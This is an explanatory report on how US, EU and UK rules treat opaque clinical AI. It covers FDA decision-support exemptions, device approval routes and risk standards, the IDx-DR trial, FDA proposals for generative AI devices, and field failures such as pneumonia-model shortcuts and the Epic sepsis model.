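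Doctors can check some recommendations without knowing how the software reached them. If a network suggests a rare hormonal disorder, the doctor can recall its symptoms, see that they fit the patient and order a blood test to confirm the disorder or rule it out. The network prompted the idea, but the doctor's decision rests on the symptoms and the test. If a network instead puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 14 percent, no test can show whether that number was right for that patient, so the doctor has to trust either the calculation or the network's record on other patients. Opaque software therefore has a stronger claim to the exemption when it suggests things that doctors can confirm than when it gives them probabilities, although the FDA does not draw this distinction.

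The three tools that the FDA describes at length as meeting the independent-review criterion don't show whether an opaque model could meet it. One applies kidney-disease guidelines, another is the cancer tool that ranks drugs from published studies, and the third compares the daily step counts of a patient with chronic lung disease with those of similar patients in a database and warns the doctor about days with missing data. In each case the doctor can look at something familiar outside the software, and the FDA does not describe any of the three as a neural network.

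The FDA's single-recommendation examples now include software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* suggests that some of the new examples could affect the growing use of large language models for summaries. But the FDA limits the radiology example to recommendations based on clinical guidelines, and excludes software that uses information nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources. This is a further obstacle for language models, because developers train them on huge collections of text and may struggle to show where a recommendation came from unless the software ties it to a named guideline that the doctor can open.

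### The transparency rule for health records

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has required some of the same disclosures from companies that make electronic health record systems. ONC's certification of these systems is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99 percent of hospitals and 91 percent of physicians had a certified system, according to ONC survey data reported in Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

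Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule has required certified systems that offer a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it. People in the industry call the result a model card. Developers also had to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The definition of a predictive tool in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) covers any algorithm or model that derives relationships from training or example data, which includes both short statistical formulas and large neural networks.

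HTI-1 required disclosure but not interpretability, so a developer could fill in all 31 attributes for a network whose individual predictions nobody could explain. The rule was useful mainly because it covered tools that the FDA did not review, such as some scores that estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital.

ONC has now repealed these requirements, effective 28 December 2026. It proposed the repeal in December 2025, in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, and received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 proposed, but it still removes every source attribute and the risk-management duties.

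Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects the whole of HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. According to Legal 500, ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings rather than cut prices. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of record systems, welcomed several changes but did not single out the AI provisions.

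Most commenters on the model cards opposed their removal. Some replied that the cards were always for the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, rather than for doctors in the middle of a shift. Before a purchase, these staff can use a card to reject a tool that its developers tested only on younger patients. Later, they can compare the tool's results with the developer's figures. Low use by doctors at the bedside is therefore weak evidence against the cards.

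ONC's finding casts more doubt on the FDA's independent-review criterion, which assumes that doctors will use information about a tool's data and validation to judge its advice. The model cards offered much of the same information, and if most doctors ignored it there, many will probably ignore it in exempt software too. The evidence is limited because ONC relied on reports from developers, who stood to save money from the repeal, and because a model card did not have to explain the advice for an individual patient. Researchers have run separate experiments on whether doctors catch more errors when they do look at an explanation.

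ONC's reference to the FDA also leaves a gap. If a predictive tool meets the four criteria, the FDA does not review it, and from 28 December ONC will not require a model card for it. Nonalgorithmic concludes that the nondiscrimination rule will then be the only federal requirement for such tools. That slightly overstates the change, because a maker that stopped giving doctors information about its data and validation could lose the exemption and be selling an unauthorised device, although the FDA would have to notice before it could act. The FDA's guidance also does not cover who paid for a tool or how its maker will monitor it after installation.

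Hospitals that want this information will have to require it in their contracts. A large hospital system may have the lawyers and data scientists to insist on it, while a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. During the consultation, hospital and clinician groups similarly objected that the repeal shifts the work of vetting AI onto them. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The department could propose that rule before the end of 2026, but ONC has not committed to any new transparency requirement.

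## What must the maker of an opaque medical device show before it is used?

Most software that fails the exemption test needs the FDA's authorisation before anyone can sell it. The maker must show how well the product performs in its intended use and how the company will control the harm that errors could cause. The FDA expects a description of the algorithm and its training data, but does not require the maker to explain how a network reached any particular output.

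### The three American routes

The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes tongue depressors, Class II includes most AI software, and Class III includes replacement heart valves, whose failure could kill. A maker's route to market depends on the class and on whether a similar product is already on sale.

Most makers of AI devices use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker chooses a device already legally on sale, called a predicate, and shows that the new product has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new product is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

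For a network that looks for strokes on CT scans, the maker's main evidence is usually a test on stored scans that were kept out of training. The maker reports the network's sensitivity, which is the share of scans with strokes that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of stroke-free scans that it leaves unflagged. The predicate, the already marketed device with which the maker compares the new one, may itself be a neural network, in which case the maker does not have to argue again that an opaque model is acceptable.

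This route can let small losses of accuracy go unnoticed. If a network flags 180 of 200 strokes in a test, its measured sensitivity is 90 percent, but the true figure could be from about 86 to 94 percent. A product slightly worse than its predicate could therefore pass and then serve as the predicate for a later product.

The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The FDA weighs the product's benefits and risks directly. If it grants the request, it creates a new device type and sets special controls, conditions that later products of that type must also meet, such as particular performance tests and warnings. According to the sponsored article in BioSpace, early AI products went through De Novo and then became predicates for later ones. In February 2018, for example, the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that alerts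 specialists to suspected strokes, after a study of 300 stored scans. Competing stroke software could then use the 510(k) route.

Premarket approval is for Class III devices. The maker must give the FDA enough scientific evidence to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective in its own right, which usually means a clinical trial. The FDA also normally inspects the manufacturing, and the maker needs approval for later changes that affect safety or effectiveness. About 40 of the AI devices in Mesko's count used neither this route nor 510(k) and probably went through De Novo.

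On all three routes, test data quality matters more for an opaque model than for a readable one, because reviewers cannot find a flaw by reading an opaque model's parameters. Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, told a conference in April 2026 that developers must train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients, MedTech Dive reported.

### IDx-DR: a result without a specialist

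In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a retinal screening program, through its De Novo pathway. The case shows what evidence persuaded the agency to let a learned system act without a specialist's reading. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company that makes IDx-DR, published the trial with colleagues in 2018. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics and sells the software as LumineticsCore.

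The investigators enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. None had a history of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. The trial tested the whole procedure, including the staff:

1. Clinic staff with no experience of eye imaging had about four hours of training. They photographed each eye, and the software told them when a picture was too poor to use.
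2. The software, which the developers had frozen before the trial, gave one of two results. Either the patient had more than mild retinopathy and needed an eye specialist, or the patient should return for screening in 12 months.
3. Certified photographers separately took wider, three-dimensional photographs and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes.
4. Graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin used those images to decide which patients really had more than mild disease. They used an established severity scale and also counted swelling at the centre of the retina.

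The investigators had set thresholds of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. Results from both the software and the reading centre were available for 819 people. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87.4 percent sensitivity) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5 percent specificity). The investigators had deliberately recruited more high-risk patients, and after correcting for this they reported 87.2 and 90.7 percent in the published paper. Another 33 people had no photographs good enough for the software to analyse.

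The trial met its targets, but only narrowly for sensitivity. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true sensitivity could have been below 85 percent. Of the 581 people whom the software cleared, 25 (about 4 percent) had disease it missed. The trial measured agreement with expert graders and did not follow patients to see whether screening saved their sight.

The narrow intended use made those misses easier to accept. Retinopathy usually worsens slowly, and a patient whose disease the software misses should be tested again a year later. The FDA also excluded patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, who need a specialist whatever the software finds. A stroke program with the same sensitivity would be far more dangerous if nobody else read the scan, because a patient with a blocked artery needs immediate treatment.

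IDx-DR is only partly opaque. It uses separate detectors for signs that an ophthalmologist would recognise, such as small haemorrhages, and then combines their outputs. A reviewer can understand this design without following the calculation inside each detector. The trial tested the complete system, so its results would have been equally strong evidence if the software had been a single network.

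### Working through the risks of a stroke alarm

A trial measures how often a device is wrong. Makers also need to work out what happens to patients when it is wrong, generally using the risk-management standard ISO 14971. The standard splits the probability of harm into the probability that a hazardous situation arises and the probability that the situation then leads to harm.

Suppose a company has built a neural network that checks CT scans for blocked large arteries in the brain. When it finds one, it alerts the stroke team and moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every scan. All the figures in this example are invented.

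The hazard is a blockage that the network fails to flag. Out of 10,000 scans, 1,000 show a blockage, and the network misses 100 of them. In 70 of those cases the staff act quickly anyway, because the patient's symptoms are obvious. In the other 30 they take the lack of a flag as reassurance and the scan waits, which is the hazardous situation. The delay leaves one in five of these patients with a disability that faster treatment would have prevented. The risk is therefore 6 cases of permanent disability per 10,000 scans. The company's own criterion allows at most 1, so the company must reduce the risk.

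ISO 14971 sets an order of preference for control measures:

1. **Safer design.** The company lowers the score at which the network raises an alert, which halves the misses to 50. It also makes sure that the software can move a scan up the queue but never down.
2. **Protective measures.** A simple timer, independent of the network, sounds if any suspected stroke scan is still unread after 10 minutes. If a scan is blurred or incomplete, the screen shows "not analysed" so that nobody mistakes a failed analysis for a clear result.
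3. **Information and training.** The instructions warn that the absence of an alert does not rule out a stroke, and the company trains staff on this point.

The company estimates that, after these changes, 2 of the 50 missed patients would wait because no alert appeared. At a rate of one in five, the residual risk would be 0.4 cases per 10,000 scans.

| Per 10,000 scans | Before controls | After controls |
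|---|---|---|
| Blockages present | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Blockages the network misses | 100 | 50 |
| Patients who wait because no alert appeared | 30 | 2 |
| Patients with avoidable disability | 6 | 0.4 |
| False alarms | 900 | 1,800 |

The last row shows why the standard also requires makers to check whether a control creates new risks. The lower alert threshold doubles the number of false alarms, so only about a third of alerts are now real, compared with half before. Staff may start to ignore alerts, and a patient with a brain haemorrhage may wait while staff check a false alarm. The company has to estimate these harms too, and then judge whether the device's benefits outweigh the total residual risk. After launch, it has to collect information from hospitals and revise its estimates if they prove wrong.

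Most of the reduction comes from the timer and the queue rules, which engineers can check by ordinary methods even though the network is opaque. The drop from 30 delayed patients to 2 is an estimate until the company shows that the controls work, for example by having radiologists and nurses use the system in simulated night shifts.

Opacity causes more trouble in estimating misses. Suppose one brand of scanner produces 2 percent of the images and the network misses half the blockages on them. Overall sensitivity would barely change, and a test set with 200 blockages would include about four from that scanner, too few to reveal the problem. An engineer might find a line of code in a hand-written program that assumes a certain image format, but with a network, the company has to suspect the scanner in advance and collect more of its images.

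In 2023 the British Standards Institution and the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation published BS/AAMI 34971, guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the ISO 14971 process and describes hazards that developers might otherwise overlook, including unrepresentative data, inconsistent labels, users who trust the output too much, and systems that change as they learn. The guidance can help a team identify the scanner as a possible source of error, but not determine how many scanners to consider.

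### What the software standard asks

IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers how companies develop and maintain medical software. It has three safety classes, based on the harm the software could contribute to even with controls outside the software in place.

| Class | Possible harm | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Planning, written requirements, system testing, version control and a process for fixing problems |
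| B | Injury that is not serious | Class A work, plus a documented architecture and tests of the software's units and of how they fit together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Class B work, plus a detailed design for every unit |

When classifying software, companies must assume that it will fail. Unlike wear on a metal part, programming mistakes do not occur at random, and there is no agreed way to calculate how likely they are. The stroke alarm would therefore start in Class C. The company might justify a lower class if hospital procedures guaranteed that a radiologist would read every scan in time even without the software.

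A neural network fits the Class C requirements badly. The code that runs the network is short and repetitive, and engineers can design and test it unit by unit, but the network's medical behaviour depends on millions of parameters that nobody designed. A company can document the architecture, the training data and the exact version of the parameters, but it can't write a detailed design that explains why each parameter has its value. It can therefore satisfy the standard on paper and still have to rely on test results to show that the network detects strokes.

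The standard also covers outside components whose development records the company does not have, which engineers call software of unknown provenance. For Class B and C software, the company must state what it needs the component to do and review the supplier's published list of known faults. This works reasonably well for a database but less well for a general-purpose language model, because the supplier cannot list every question the model answers wrongly.

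### Approving updates in advance

Developers often want to retrain a network after its release, for instance when hospitals buy new scanners. They normally must submit a new application to the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. They can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in the original application, so that the FDA reviews the planned changes in advance.

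FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected effects. The plan can accompany an application on any of the three routes. An earlier edition (2024) divides the method into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Its examples include software for patient monitoring, skin lesions and ventilator settings.

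For the stroke alarm, the plan might work like this:

- **The change.** The company may retrain the network to handle scans from two named brands of scanner. The intended use stays the same.
- **The method.** Engineers collect at least 300 blockages from each brand, keep the test patients separate from the training patients, and release the update only if sensitivity reaches 95 percent on the new scanners and does not fall on the old ones.
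- **The effects.** The company assesses the risk that the update will raise more false alarms and explains how it would withdraw a faulty version.

The company can release the update without another application if it passes the tests. The plan does not cover an update that fails, or one that makes the network detect haemorrhages as well. The FDA approves the tests before it knows what the new parameters will be, which suits opaque models because reviewers could learn little from reading the parameters.

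The plan's value depends on its tests, because a retrained network can improve on average and still get wrong some scans that the old version got right. If an update catches 50 blockages that the old version missed and misses 30 that the old version caught, overall sensitivity rises, but a hospital whose patients resemble those 30 is worse off. A careful plan would report both numbers and set a limit on the new misses.

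The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), several years before Congress gave it explicit authority. The current guidance dates from August 2025.

The FDA's broader guidance on the life cycle of AI devices, published in January 2025, is still a draft. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, reported that its 67 pages cover user interfaces, risks and data throughout a product's life. The draft also recommends what to include in an application, such as how the developers built and validated the model. The FDA gave the final version second-tier priority for fiscal 2026 and did not finish it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that it moved up to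 the top tier for fiscal 2027, which began in October. Until the FDA finishes the guidance, companies can use the draft as a sign of what reviewers are likely to want.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union relies on notified bodies, which are independent organisations that governments designate to check products. Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It rises to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body must assess products in all three classes. The stroke alarm could fall into IIb or III, depending on whether the assessors think it guides care or makes the diagnosis.

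Rule 11 classifies software by the consequences of the decisions it supports, regardless of how opaque the software is. The EU's AI Act adds duties that relate more directly to opacity. It classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, which covers most diagnostic software.

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. They must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". A network that offers no explanations can therefore comply if the instructions contain enough information for hospitals to interpret its results.

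Under Article 14, the system's design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For the stroke alarm, that might mean a screen that shows the suspicious artery beside the alert and a button that returns the scan to the ordinary queue. The Act doesn't specify how a radiologist who cannot follow the system's calculation should know when to override its output.

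Neither article yet applies to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in products of this kind. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, sets 2 August 2028 as the latest date instead. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act that already covers aviation, where these duties reach products only through the sector's own law. The Commission took comments until 23 June 2026 on draft guidance about which systems count as high-risk, and it plans more guidance on the duties themselves, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*.

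Britain's device rules still derive from older EU directives, which let the makers of much low-risk software declare their own compliance. In its July 2026 life sciences plan, the government promised a reformed system with a domestic certification route (summarised in Jones Day, 2026).

England also has two clinical safety standards for health IT that apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that installs the product. Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management, keep a hazard log, and produce a clinical safety case.

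The manufacturer's and the hospital's safety cases cover different facts. The maker of the stroke alarm knows the network's error rate on each brand of scanner, while the hospital knows that it has one radiologist on duty at night and that alerts go to a shared phone that loses its signal in the basement. An alarm could satisfy the manufacturer's case and still be unsafe in that hospital. American device law does not require the hospital to write such a case, and software that falls outside the FDA's definition of a device needs no safety case from anyone. The English approach also has a weakness, because no central regulator has to approve either document before use, so a hurried safety officer could sign a poor one.

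### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

These methods depend on a fairly fixed task. Testers can count how many blockages a stroke network finds, but a medical chatbot may receive almost any question and may answer the same question differently on different days. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA tried to work out what evidence could replace an exhaustive test.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, published on Mondaq, argues that it almost certainly would. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The agency's list for fiscal 2027 includes draft guidance on the subject, but Covington notes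 that key guidance on earlier AI devices came years after the FDA's first discussion paper in 2019.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) disputes the US health department's statement to MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised no generative AI device. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with applications, points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients, while a fixed protocol controls the medical decisions. The two sides may differ only in what they count as a generative AI device. If Innolitics describes it correctly, UpDoc shows one way to get a language model through the 510(k) route, which is to keep the model out of the dangerous step, the medical decisions.

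#### Two axes of risk

The FDA's framework classifies each function of a product by what the function does and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. What the function does ranges from giving general information, to directing a user towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash carries little risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries a great deal, even though the software only supplies information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection ranks lower in risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. The FDA would also look at what an output does, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not turn a firm instruction into general information.

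*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is useful but incomplete. More independence makes a model's errors more likely to reach the patient, though not more frequent. In the stroke example, staff caught 70 of the network's 100 misses, but they would have caught none if the network had worked alone.

The law firm WSGR notes that even a measurement that comes with no instruction to act can be risky if users cannot check it. The same output may also carry more risk when it goes to a patient than to a doctor, or to a general practitioner than to a specialist. Here the FDA considers whether a person can verify the answer, which matters more for safety than whether they can understand the model.

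Business groups broadly support the framework. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the axes but asks the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that is not legally a device. Covington identifies a larger gap in that the FDA does not explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to Classes I to III, so a company can place its chatbot on the grid and still not know whether it needs a trial.

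#### The competency assessment

The FDA reasons that examiners test a doctor's knowledge and judgment without covering every case the doctor might meet, and that supervisors then watch the doctor at work. A generative device would go through similar stages, and the FDA would assess the finished product rather than the general-purpose model inside it.

The maker would begin with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and cases. Innolitics counts ten elements in the FDA's scheme:

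- Three concern safety: whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended scope, and admits uncertainty.
- Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as drug doses, and communication.
- Two concern generalisation: whether answers stay consistent when the tester rewords a question, and whether performance holds up across groups of patients.
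- One applies only to agentic devices, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. It includes stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

Excessive caution would also count as a failure. A chatbot that sent every patient with a headache to the emergency department would catch all the brain haemorrhages but would also do harm.

The maker would then confirm the results in clinical conditions. The FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients:

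1. running the device on stored data from real patients;
2. running it alongside normal care while hiding its answers from the staff (shadow deployment);
3. having trained actors play patients;
4. having clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
5. running a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

Low-risk devices might need only the early methods. Where a question has no single correct answer, the maker might compare the device's answers with those of a panel of qualified clinicians or a typical practising doctor.

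The comparison with medical training has limits, because examiners can infer a lot from a doctor's correct answers only by knowing roughly how people learn medicine. Someone who can manage a complicated heart attack will almost certainly recognise a simple one. Nobody can assume this of a language model, which may solve the hard case and fail when a patient describes the easy one in slang. Rewording the questions, as the FDA suggests, tests for that problem directly. But if a device handles 3,000 test emergencies without a miss, the result supports a miss rate below about 0.1 percent only for emergencies like those in the test. The FDA also recognises that a public benchmark may have leaked into the model's training data, in which case a high score might reflect memory.

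Lenz, a device regulation specialist, thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Makers normally derive their pass marks from written design requirements, and she objects that the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Neural networks in general lack such a specification, and benchmarking does not supply one. Someone still has to decide what a good answer is and how many bad answers patients should have to tolerate.

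#### Other companies' models and checks after sale

Many device makers will build on a language model from another company, which may keep its training data secret and change the model without notice. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file describing the model, which device makers could refer to without seeing. Reviewers would then know more about the model than the device maker does, but the maker would still have to prove that its own product works. The agency acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to take part. A device maker can partly protect itself by paying for a fixed version of the model and repeating its benchmarks whenever the supplier changes anything.

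The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers would repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, which would also lower its clients' costs before launch. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring continues as both change.

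However, monitoring by sample can be slow to find rare failures. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, 1,000 of them emergencies, and misses 10 of those emergencies. Clinicians who read a random 1 percent of the conversations would find a miss about once every ten months, by which time about 100 would have occurred. Reviewers could find misses sooner by concentrating on conversations that mention chest pain or other warning signs, but only for dangers someone has thought to look for. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered makers a similar exchange before, in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her firm's experience has been reluctant to follow through.

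## How has opaque clinical AI performed in use, and how are its failures found?

Opaque clinical AI has a mixed record. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, an opaque system helped radiologists find more breast cancers with far fewer readings. In a check by University of Michigan researchers, a sepsis alarm installed in hundreds of American hospitals missed two thirds of cases. Researchers found this weakness, and the two hidden shortcuts described first, by examining models or testing them on new patients. None of these problems was discovered through the official system for reporting device faults.

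### Two hidden shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold once the model is in use. The best-known medical example dates from the mid-1990s, when a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the rest at home.

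Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors. (AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.)

A less accurate model with readable rules included a strange one, that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using this pattern to decide who could go home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had kept them alive.

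Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the project team assumed the networks had learned the same pattern. The team knew how to fix it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but chose logistic regression instead because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

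An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Patients with asthma in the test records had also gone to intensive care and survived, so the shortcut would have improved the networks' scores.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up a separate curve for each factor, so a doctor can check the curves one at a time. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression on the same patients. The curves showed lower risk for people with asthma and also, as the team had suspected, revealed other patterns: risk was lower for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, whom hospitals may have treated sooner. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the 1990s rule-based system had produced no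 rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had noticed those patterns.

A neural network that reads images is harder to check because it has no list of medical factors to go through. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of Mount Sinai's images but in about 1 percent of the others.

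The researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the two hospitals apart. A formula that ranked patients only by hospital, ignoring the X-rays, scored 0.861.

A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Saliency heatmaps highlighted the metal token that technicians place on patients to mark left or right, but the hospital could also be identified from most other regions of the image. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency X-rays from ward X-rays every time. The researchers looked through the images by hand and found that this was because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images had inverted colours.

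Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The network that scored highest in the developers' own test therefore scored lowest in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but other researchers have seen similar drops. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

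### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis mortality rises 4 percent for each hour that treatment is delayed, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of health record software, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

The first version was a logistic regression, the type of model the pneumonia team had chosen because people could read it. The formula was simple, but the model was opaque because it was proprietary.

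In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time, so its alerts gave doctors little new information.

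The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on those labels learns to predict sepsis that doctors have already recognised. Singh's team gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

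Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### Why most sepsis alerts are false

The share of alerts that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, *s* is the model's sensitivity, and *f* is its false-alarm rate, the share of patients without the condition who set off an alert.

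About 66 of every 1,000 stays in the 2021 study involved sepsis. The model caught a third of those, or 22. It also raised false alarms in 17 percent of the other 934 stays, or 159. Staff therefore received 181 alerts, of which 12 percent were correct.

Even if the model had caught all 66 cases, only 29 percent of its alerts would have been correct at the same false-alarm rate. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 4 percent would have helped more, because 37 percent of alerts would then have been correct even if the model still missed two thirds of the cases.

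Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. It is harder to interpret than the first version but more accurate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

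The table uses the published rates to show what staff would see per 1,000 visits, counting only the first alert in each visit. For the second version, the researchers chose an alert threshold at each site that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Version and site | Sepsis cases | Right alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
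|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan | 66 | 22 | 159 | 12% |
| Second version, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 165 | 13% |
| Second version, Oregon | 64 | 38 | 110 | 26% |
| Second version, Emory (Atlanta) | 35 | 21 | 63 | 25% |
| Second version, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 18 | 11 | 43 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the fewest false alerts. But its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

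If a hospital responded to every high score, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that begins within the next 12 hours, which is worse than the table suggests. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after each one reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

The 60 percent sensitivity also omits some patients with sepsis. During the first hour, the second version cannot give reliable scores until a blood count is available. At Michigan, the researchers excluded the 30 percent of patients with sepsis who already met the criteria by then. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42 percent.

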